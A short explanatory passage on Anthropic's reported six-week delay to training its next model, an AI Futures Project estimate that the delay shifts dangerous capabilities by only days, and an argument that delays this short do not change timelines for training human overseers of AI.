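Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, though smaller experiments would continue. The company would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

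The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is probably small because Anthropic's other research and its competitors' work continue. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the time to make its next model safer, or if other companies follow its example.

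A few days make no difference to the training of overseers. Someone who starts three years of research work in January 2027 would finish around the end of 2029. For her to finish in time, a slowdown would have to push back the December 2027 date by about two years, or the December 2028 date by about one. If a good course could shorten the training to one year, she would finish around the first date and a year before the second, without any slowdown.
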